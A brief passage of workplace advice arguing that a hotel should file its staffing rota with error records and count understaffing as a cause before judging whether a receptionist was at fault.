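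The hotel should keep the rota in the same file. If one receptionist was on duty with a full lobby and 60 drafts to send, the hotel should record the staffing as a cause of the error before it decides whether the receptionist did anything wrong.
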